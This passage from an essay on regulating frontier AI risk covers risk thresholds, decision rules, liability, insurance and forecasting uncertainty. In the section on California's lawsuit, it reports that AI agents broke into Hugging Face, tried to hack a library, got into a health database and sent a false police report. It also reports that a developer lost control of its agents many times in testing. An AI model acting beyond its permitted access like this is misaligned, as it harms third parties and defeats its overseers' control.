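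The next step is to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. (The figures in this example are invented.)

1. Five groups try to carry out such an attack each year, and each has a 1% chance of success without the model.
2. A model that can guide novices through the hardest steps would raise each group's chance to 2%.
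3. The chance of at least one successful attack would rise by nearly five percentage points, almost 50 times the permitted increase.
4. The developer therefore makes this ability a capability threshold. It may release a model that crosses the threshold only with safeguards that remove about 98% of the added risk.

Testers can then check each new model for the ability instead of estimating the chance of an attack. Without a risk threshold, a developer might unknowingly set limits for biology and hacking that allow very different levels of danger.

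Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise against basing the decision on a risk threshold alone, mainly because current estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A strict limit also gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate. Another is to have a high estimate trigger outside testing or a report to the regulator instead of an automatic ban.

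For now, they would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability is valuable enough. This is sensible given the quality of the estimates, but it makes the threshold one more consideration to weigh rather than a limit that holds whatever the cost.

### Limits on capability

More recent proposals would limit how capable AI may become. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

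OpenAI proposed a more gradual approach on November 22, 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. The limits would apply to a model's perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. A developer would not cross the first limit until it had reached a specific milestone in monitoring its models' behavior.

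OpenAI reports the score as loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. The older model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and the newer one's as a choice among 2.1.

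On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea of a limit that holds whatever the cost. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argued that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind.

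*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism goes too far, because a limit that loosens only after someone proves that a safeguard works can still stop a developer for years. HSE also allows an unacceptable activity to go ahead once the operator has made it safer. But without a numerical limit or an inspector, each company would decide when it had done enough.

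Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, so they would fall on the same side of a limit on loss, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability.

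Kaplan also warned that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The companies' scores are also not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan suggests, among other things, placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators could see whether a company was meeting its limit, but someone would still have to decide how much capability was too much.

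### Choosing without probabilities

All these limits involve some judgment of how likely harm is. Decision theorists have proposed rules for when the probabilities are unknown. The simplest is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances.

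Suppose that a government can allow a model's release, delay it for a year to add safeguards, or ban it permanently. It values the outcomes for society as follows:

| Option | Value if the model is safe | Value if it is dangerous | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay | 60 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under maximin the government bans the model, because a ban guarantees a result no worse than 0. Under minimax regret it delays the model. If it knew the probability of danger and wanted the best average result, it would release the model when that probability was below about 4%, delay it between 4% and 55%, and ban it above that.

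A third approach reserves special caution for ruin, meaning harm from which there is no recovery. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued that society should not weigh costs against benefits in the usual way when an action could cause irreversible harm on a global scale. Small chances of ruin add up, so approving each new generation of AI because its own risk is small could eventually make ruin likely. If each generation carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the total chance would be about 9.5% over a hundred generations and about 63% over a thousand.

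Cost-benefit analysis can account for this by adding up the risk over the whole series and counting everything that extinction would destroy. The argument from ruin is therefore a good reason not to judge each model in isolation, but a weaker reason to refuse a tiny risk that will be taken only once.

### When maximin makes sense

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House office that reviews US regulations, argued in *Maximin* (2020) that regulators who followed the rule would usually make people worse off. But Sunstein named four situations in which eliminating the worst case could make sense:

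- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- It is very improbable but so bad that the expected loss is still large.
- The probabilities have a "fat tail", so that extreme outcomes are much likelier than people would normally expect.
- Nobody can assign probabilities at all.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing, so maximin adds little. The other two fit frontier AI better. Even in those, Sunstein urged caution about using maximin if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. A new technology may offer a small or unknown chance of something wonderful, and that chance deserves attention for the same reasons as a small or unknown chance of disaster.

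The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suited people who cared little about gains above the minimum they could guarantee themselves. Altman and Brockman would deny that this applies to AI, since they expect it to help find treatments for diseases. Rawls's condition fits a year's delay better than a permanent ban, which would give up all of the benefits instead of only some.

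Maximin takes no account of how large those benefits are. If a safe model were worth 100 million in the table instead of 100, the government would still ban it. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

Minimax regret does count lost benefits, but it has the odd result that adding an option the government rejects can change which of the other options it should choose. Suppose the government could also fund defenses, which would be worth −50 if the model is safe and 60 if it is dangerous. The greatest regret from delaying rises from 50 to 110, because the defenses would have done better in the dangerous case. The greatest regret from the ban remains 100, and the greatest regret from the defenses is 150. Under minimax regret, the government should now ban the model instead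 of delaying it.

Precaution can also forbid every option. Releasing a powerful model might lead to a catastrophe, but so might banning it, if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic or if a more reckless developer builds one instead. When the worst outcome is extinction either way, maximin gives no reason to prefer one option to the other. A defender of maximin can set aside one of the disasters only by judging it less likely, which brings probability into the decision without requiring anyone to state or defend an estimate.

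A risk threshold sets a numerical limit, but someone must still estimate the risk to apply it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and experts put a model's risk somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The developer cannot release the model if it must prove that the risk is below the limit, but it can if the regulator must prove that the risk is above it. The burden of proof matters more here than the exact limit, since doubling or halving the limit would change neither result.

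Placing the burden on the developer is the safer choice, but it could keep many harmless models off the market. HSE records the criticism that fixed limits often lead officials to assume the worst case, which exaggerates the danger and makes safety needlessly expensive. Wrongly refusing a harmless model does less damage if the refusal is temporary and the developer can apply again with better safeguards or evidence.

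## Whose losses and whose benefits are counted

Someone must decide which costs and benefits to compare before applying a disproportion factor. A developer that leaves out most of the harm will refuse worthwhile safeguards even with a factor of ten, and a regulator that leaves out most of the benefits of AI may delay models that would have saved lives.

### What a company can lose

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose the money they invested but don't have to pay its remaining debts. If the company causes more damage than it can pay for, victims or taxpayers bear the rest. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

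Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to Mowshowitz. At $10 million per life, that would cover compensation for about 13,000 deaths. The company could also sell its business, though buyers would pay much less for it after a disaster.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and one of its models could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, the equivalent of a million deaths. A safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. That reduction is worth 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year, to society. The developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so the safeguard is worth only $1 billion a year to it. If the safeguard cost $2.5 billion a year, a developer that cared only about its return would refuse it, even if it knew it would have to pay claims up to its full worth.

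The gap is even wider for measures that limit the damage, such as a faster way to shut down a model that has escaped. If a measure reduced the cost of the disaster from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, the developer would gain nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

A company can try to correct this through its own governance rules. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Delaware law also leaves directors to decide how much weight to give outsiders' interests against those of stockholders.

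### Whether insurers would correct the problem

Insurance turns the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly premium. If the insurer charges careful companies less, a developer can save money now by taking precautions against a disaster that may never happen.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can inspect their customers, require precautions, make customers bear part of each loss and pay for safety research. But some insurers have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from wider use of AI insurance but did not fund the research.

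Trout expects insurers to help least where the risks are small or where a product harms its own buyers, who can already punish the seller by no longer buying from it. Insurers could do most to prevent catastrophes that harm third parties, but these are also the losses they are least able to cover. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

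Developers have had trouble insuring much smaller losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its lawsuits might require. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Such a reserve may pay some victims sooner, but it doesn't increase the amount the company can lose.

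Ordinary insurers are withdrawing AI coverage too. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report in The Information that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". If a policy excludes all AI damage, a business can't lower its premium by choosing a safer model.

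Trout proposes requiring the few largest developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They would all use one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to check on their safety. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, and thinks the system would work best if developers were liable whether or not they were at fault.

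How much the developer values the safeguard depends heavily on the size of its insurance policy. Suppose the $1 trillion developer has to buy $100 billion of cover. At a 0.3% yearly chance of disaster, a fair premium is $300 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce it by $100 million. The remaining $9.9 trillion of damage would still bankrupt the developer, so reducing that risk is worth another $1 billion a year to it, as before. The total of $1.1 billion is still less than the safeguard's $2.5 billion cost. The developer would value the safeguard at the full $10 billion only if it had $9 trillion of cover, which, with its own $1 trillion, would pay for the whole disaster.

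A smaller policy could still help a developer that underestimates its own risk. If the founders put the chance of disaster at 0.01% and the insurer charges for a 0.3% chance, the premium gives the founders a reason to reconsider their estimate.

The United States has faced a similar problem with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get. The Act helps to pay victims quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage from an accident.

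### Competition and the cost of caution

Competition makes safety look more expensive to a company than it is to society. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose ground to competitors if it delayed or withheld a model. When a customer moves to a rival, the first company loses a sale, but the rival earns the profit and the customer still gets a model. Society loses only the difference in value between the two products.

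Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $500 million in profit, $450 million of which would go to its rivals. If customers were just as happy with the rivals' models, the delay would cost society $50 million. It would pass a social cost-benefit test if it prevented $100 million of expected harm. Under gross disproportion with a factor of three, the developer would have to accept a cost of up to $300 million to prevent that harm. But the British rule counts the developer's full $500 million of lost profit, so the developer could refuse the delay, even though the rule is supposed to favor safety more than a cost-benefit test does.

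Competition also discourages safety research. Trout points out that the company doing the research pays for it up front, while its rivals share the results. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 could damage every AI developer's reputation, but the company that caused it would count only the damage to its own.

### The Hand formula

Courts can make a company count strangers' losses by making it pay for them. In American negligence law, the best-known test for when it must pay comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Nobody was aboard to notice that it was leaking, because its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Under Hand's test, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident,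 *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

If *P* is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, this is almost the same as social cost-benefit analysis. It is less demanding than the British test from *Edwards*.

| | Hand formula | *Edwards*, as applied under the 1974 Act |
|---|---|---|
| When a company must act | If the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents | Unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
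| Who must prove the case on cost | The injured person | The company |
| What has to happen first | Someone suffers harm | The company exposes someone to a risk |
| Usual result | Damages | A criminal penalty |

For frontier AI, the burden of proof may matter more than the disproportion factor. An injured person in the United States has to identify a safeguard the developer should have used and show that it was worth the cost, though the developer holds most of the evidence. A British employer has to produce that evidence itself.

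Neither system lets a company defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case, also decided by Hand, in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. They infer that voluntary AI standards may already have legal effect, since a court could use them as evidence of what is reasonable.

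A negligence rule can also make a company spend more on safety than limited liability alone would suggest, because a developer that takes every precaution the law requires owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway. Without the $2.5 billion safeguard, the $1 trillion developer expects to pay 0.3% of $1 trillion, or $3 billion a year, in damages. With it, the developer expects to pay none, so buying the safeguard saves money. But if the safeguard cost $5 billion, it would be cheaper for the developer to be negligent, even though the safeguard is worth $10 billion to society. The calculation also assumes that courts can reliably tell, perhaps years later, whether the developer took enough care, but in practice juries rarely calculate whether a precaution was worth its cost.

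### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance law and on its unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It does not rely on negligence.

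Bonta alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, with safeguards removed and too little oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta argues that other internet users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from such tests. If a library buys extra security because of OpenAI's experiments, OpenAI won't count that loss unless someone makes the company pay for it.

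Negligence law would cover few of these losses, because plaintiffs generally must have been hurt and can recover only their own damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI developers, lists several such incidents, in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Few of the victims would find one incident worth suing over, even if the total damage were large.

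*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A court order is meant to prevent a disaster, so it doesn't depend on how much the company could pay after one. Taking the profits would remove the reward for carelessness without requiring an estimate of the total harm. But that could be difficult with a company that loses money, since the court would have to work out how much OpenAI gained from these particular practices.

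An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. This would be a weak defense to a negligence claim, as the tugboat case shows. It is a better policy argument, because an order against one developer helps its competitors. The nonprofits avoid this by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together.

The nuisance claim could also bring the benefits of AI into the case. A nuisance has to be unreasonable, and the California Supreme Court said in *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996) that the main test is whether the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. OpenAI could therefore argue that its models help people. Bonta accepts in his complaint that AI may lead to scientific breakthroughs and economic growth, but argues that it can do so only if developers build it safely.

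### Benefits to other people

British safety law gives a company less room to make that argument, because the company may count its own lost profit but not its customers' losses. ONR also tells its inspectors to leave out national needs such as decarbonization and "keeping the lights on", because it has neither the authority nor the expertise to judge them. ONR may still consider the wider public interest when it decides how to enforce the law.

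A developer's lost profit is a poor estimate of lost public benefit because it can be far too low or far too high. In a 2004 paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. If the same were true of AI, a safety measure that cost a developer $1 billion in profit could deprive society of about $45 billion. But if customers could switch to an equally good model, they would lose almost nothing.

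The case for counting these benefits is clearest when they are lives saved. Suppose that a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 people a year, and that a three-month delay in its release would delay the treatments equally. The delay would lead to 2,500 deaths. If it also lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 1,000 lives on average. A social cost-benefit analysis would reject the delay. Under the British rule, those 1,000 lives would be valued at $10 billion, and a developer that stood to lose $1 billion in profit would have to wait, even though the delay would cause 1,500 more deaths than it prevented.

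Supporters of the British approach can reply that the people who would gain from a new technology are often not the people it endangers. A patient's hope of a cure doesn't obviously entitle a company to put someone else at risk without their consent. This reply works better for local dangers than for global ones, since nearly everyone might benefit from new medicines and would also be in danger from an AI catastrophe.

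Another reply is that the benefits are uncertain and the companies promising them have something to sell. Anthropic told investors that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nobody can yet say how many lives a particular model would save, or how soon. New drugs also need clinical trials, which can take years however quickly a model identifies a molecule. In the example, if delaying the model by three months held up the treatments by less than about five weeks, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused.

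The benefits should count when a developer or regulator is considering whether to delay or withhold a model, because the loss could be large. But someone other than the developer should check any estimate of them, using the same standard of evidence as for the risk. The developer should also have to explain why it couldn't give medical researchers supervised access in the meantime, which might preserve most of the benefit. The question hardly matters for many other safety measures, such as better protection for a model's weights, because they do little to delay a cure.

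### The argument from careless rivals

A cautious developer may also fear that if it slows down, a less careful company will take the lead. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

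Suppose that a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe from a developer's own model by 0.5 percentage points, but would also give a careless rival a better chance of leading the industry. Suppose too that the risk of catastrophe is two points higher if that rival leads. The delay would then reduce the overall risk only if it raised the rival's chance of leading by less than 25 points. A 10-point rise would add 0.2 points of risk, which is less than the delay removes, while a 30-point rise would add 0.6 points, which is more.

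A social cost-benefit analysis should include this effect if there is evidence for it. But every developer can believe its rivals are the careless ones. If five companies each refuse to slow down for this reason, at least some must be wrong about being safer than the others, and all five go faster. A company that races also gives its rivals a reason to speed up, which the simple calculation leaves out.

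Even when the argument is right, it applies only to measures that would make the developer lose its lead. It doesn't justify poor monitoring of a test environment unless the monitoring takes so much computing power that it slows development. Protecting a model's weights makes it harder for a careless rival to catch up by stealing them, so here the argument is a reason to spend more.

The argument also concerns a developer acting alone. Some developers' safety policies address this by letting them relax certain commitments if rivals don't match them. A government that applied the same requirement to every developer in its territory would remove most of the problem at home. It would still have to consider how close foreign developers were and whether they would agree to similar limits.

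A lead makes the world safer only if the leading company uses it to be more careful. A six-month lead could allow six months of testing before a dangerous step. If the company refuses every delay because a rival might catch up, the public gets little from having the more careful company in front.

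## What the rules require when the probability is unknown

Most of the examples so far took the probability of a disaster as given. For frontier AI, that probability is usually the least certain number in the calculation, and an error in it can reverse what a rule requires.

### One measure at three probabilities

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. A safety measure would halve that chance and cost the developer $2 billion a year. (These figures are invented.) It would prevent an average of 50 deaths a year, worth $500 million at $10 million a life.

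Under social cost-benefit analysis, the developer may refuse the measure, because it costs four times what it is worth. Under gross disproportion with a factor of ten, it has to spend up to $5 billion, so it must adopt the measure. A developer that considers only its own return will refuse. If it can lose at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, the measure saves it $5 million a year on average.

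Under a risk threshold that forbids any model with a yearly chance above 1 in 15,000, the developer must adopt the measure or an equally effective one, or withdraw the model.

The verdicts change if the true probability is ten times higher or lower:

| | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the measure to society | $5 billion | $500 million | $50 million |
| Value of the measure to the developer | $50 million | $5 million | $500,000 |
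| Return on investment | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Social CBA | Adopt | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gross disproportion, factor of ten | Adopt | Adopt | Refuse |
| Threshold of 1 in 15,000 | Not enough: do more or withdraw | Adopt or withdraw | Not needed |

Cost-benefit analysis and gross disproportion disagree only at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and even there the result depends on the disproportion factor. With a factor of three, John Locke's figure for risks to workers, the developer would have to spend no more than $1.5 billion and could refuse the measure.

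Suppose the measure also makes the model less useful, so that users lose $4 billion a year. The cost to society rises to $6 billion. At 1 in 1,000, the $5 billion benefit no longer covers that cost, so the measure now fails CBA at all three probabilities. The British form of gross disproportion excludes users' losses, so its verdicts don't change. If the law did count those losses, the developer would no longer have to adopt the measure at 1 in 10,000, because the $6 billion cost exceeds the $5 billion limit. At 1 in 1,000 the limit is $50 billion, so the developer would still have to adopt it.

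Tripling the cost has the same effect on these verdicts as dividing the probability by three. A regulator who leaves out users' losses can therefore be as wrong as one who overestimates the probability threefold.

### What a disproportion factor corrects

Under gross disproportion, a developer must act unless *C* is greater than *k* · Δ*p* · *L*. This is the same as CBA with the risk reduction, Δ*p*, multiplied by *k*. In the table, gross disproportion at 1 in 10,000 gives the same verdict as CBA at 1 in 1,000.

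A factor of ten therefore exactly makes up for a developer's estimate that is ten times too low. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, the developer can still refuse measures worth almost ten times their cost. If it is right, the developer may have to buy measures that cost ten times what they are worth, or a hundred times if the estimate is ten times too high.

This way of justifying the factor stops making sense at high probabilities, because an estimate of 20% can't be ten times too low.

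The correction should also depend on how wide the uncertainty is. A developer will often report its middle estimate, with the true value equally likely to be higher or lower. Expected loss depends on the average, which is greater than the middle estimate when the high values are much further away than the low ones. If the uncertainty forms a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, and about two-thirds of it lies within a factor of ten of the middle estimate, the average is about 14 times that estimate. If two-thirds lies within a factor of three, the average is only 1.8 times as high. A tenfold correction is therefore roughly right in the first case but far too large in the second.

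### How far apart the estimates are

In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. Kauk (2026) found in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A regulator who used the mean would reach the same verdicts as one who used the median with a disproportion factor of about three.

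Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, but this agreement is weak evidence because the models probably learned from many of the same texts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. A developer that asks its own model how dangerous AI is will mostly get an average of what people have already written.

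More specific questions also produce wide ranges of estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 people discussed their disagreements about the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about human-caused disease outbreaks, accidental or deliberate, that kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

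| Estimate | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030: median expert, if AI progress is slow or rapid | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100: skeptical and concerned groups | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Human-caused outbreak in 2028: middle half of forecasters | 0.005% | 1% | 200 |

Each of these ranges is wider than a factor of ten. The forecasts for 2030 differ by more than that even though they come from the same panel, so a developer would need to know how fast AI will progress to choose between them. The skeptical and concerned groups' estimates are so far apart that at least one must be wrong by a factor of 13 or more. Neither group changed its estimates much after working with the other.

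Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A developer that uses only one expert's range will therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

Some of the spread comes from how surveys word their questions and define catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different wordings can produce substantially different answers. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nobody took further precautions. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's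 panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, a much longer period. The MIT panel also counted $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, but it included harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, and many of its 18 risks overlap. A company and its regulator could therefore cite different respectable surveys to support opposing positions.

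### Who has been right so far

Regulators could give more weight to the most accurate forecasters, but this has not worked well for long-term risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risk.

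Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Later forecasts have also underestimated the pace. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

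Forecasters have also made the opposite error, overestimating what AI lets people do. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete all three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists made the worst predictions and superforecasters the best. A regulator can't correct for both kinds of error by raising or lowering every expert estimate, because experts have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

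### Building an estimate from parts

Some researchers break a disaster into steps and estimate each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for ransomware attacks on small businesses. Language models simulating experts made estimates for all nine kinds.

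For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Errors multiply in a model of this kind. If each of the four inputs is half its true value, the result is a sixteenth of what it should be, and a disproportion factor of ten will not make up for that. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The models are more useful for finding out why people disagree. Two experts whose totals differ tenfold may find that they mainly disagree about how many criminals will try.

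The range around the result may also be too narrow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each input on their own, discuss their answers and then revise them. Their ranges cover uncertainty "within the bounds of the model" but leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong.

A risk estimate could be wrong because it omits something. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can yet list the ways in which frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, let alone assign each a probability. A drug regulator worried about liver damage at least knows what it looks like. Any disaster missing from an AI developer's list counts as zero in the estimate, so the estimate is too low unless the developer has overestimated the listed risks. This is one of the better reasons for a disproportion factor, though it doesn't show how large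 the factor should be.

Regulators have not settled on a method either. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no agreement on what qualifies. Engineers can specify most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but the ways a general-purpose model might fail are not similarly limited.

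### How much a safeguard helps

There is even less evidence on how much of the risk a safeguard removes. Murray and colleagues point out that developers who rely on capability thresholds never measure the risk itself, so they can't know how much their safeguards reduce it. Developers hire testers, called red teams, to try to defeat the safeguards. But Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that real attackers may be more inventive than the testers, and that people may use the model in ways the testers never tried.

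One of the few numerical estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave the following answers:

| Situation | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
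| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for developers to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaking (using prompts to get around their refusals). The other was a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Together they would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. At $10 million a life, that reduction would be worth at least $8.5 billion a year, so the two safeguards together would pass a cost-benefit test if they cost less than that.

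An AI developer controls only the first safeguard, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the benefit that safeguard would provide. If DNA screening provided most of it, protecting the model might be worth only a small part of the $8.5 billion. The forecasts also depend on the forecasters' judgment, and most of them thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. An OpenAI model called o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts in the MIT study were less confident in precautions. They thought five of the 24 risks would still have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective steps.

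Uncertainty about a safeguard is a weaker reason for a disproportion factor than uncertainty about the danger. A measure that the developer expects to halve the risk could at best remove all of it, which is twice the expected benefit, but it could also be a tenth as effective as expected, or useless. In the worked case, if the measure removed 5% of the risk instead of 50%, it would be worth $50 million a year at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the developer could refuse it even with a factor of ten.

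### When the worst outcome has no limit

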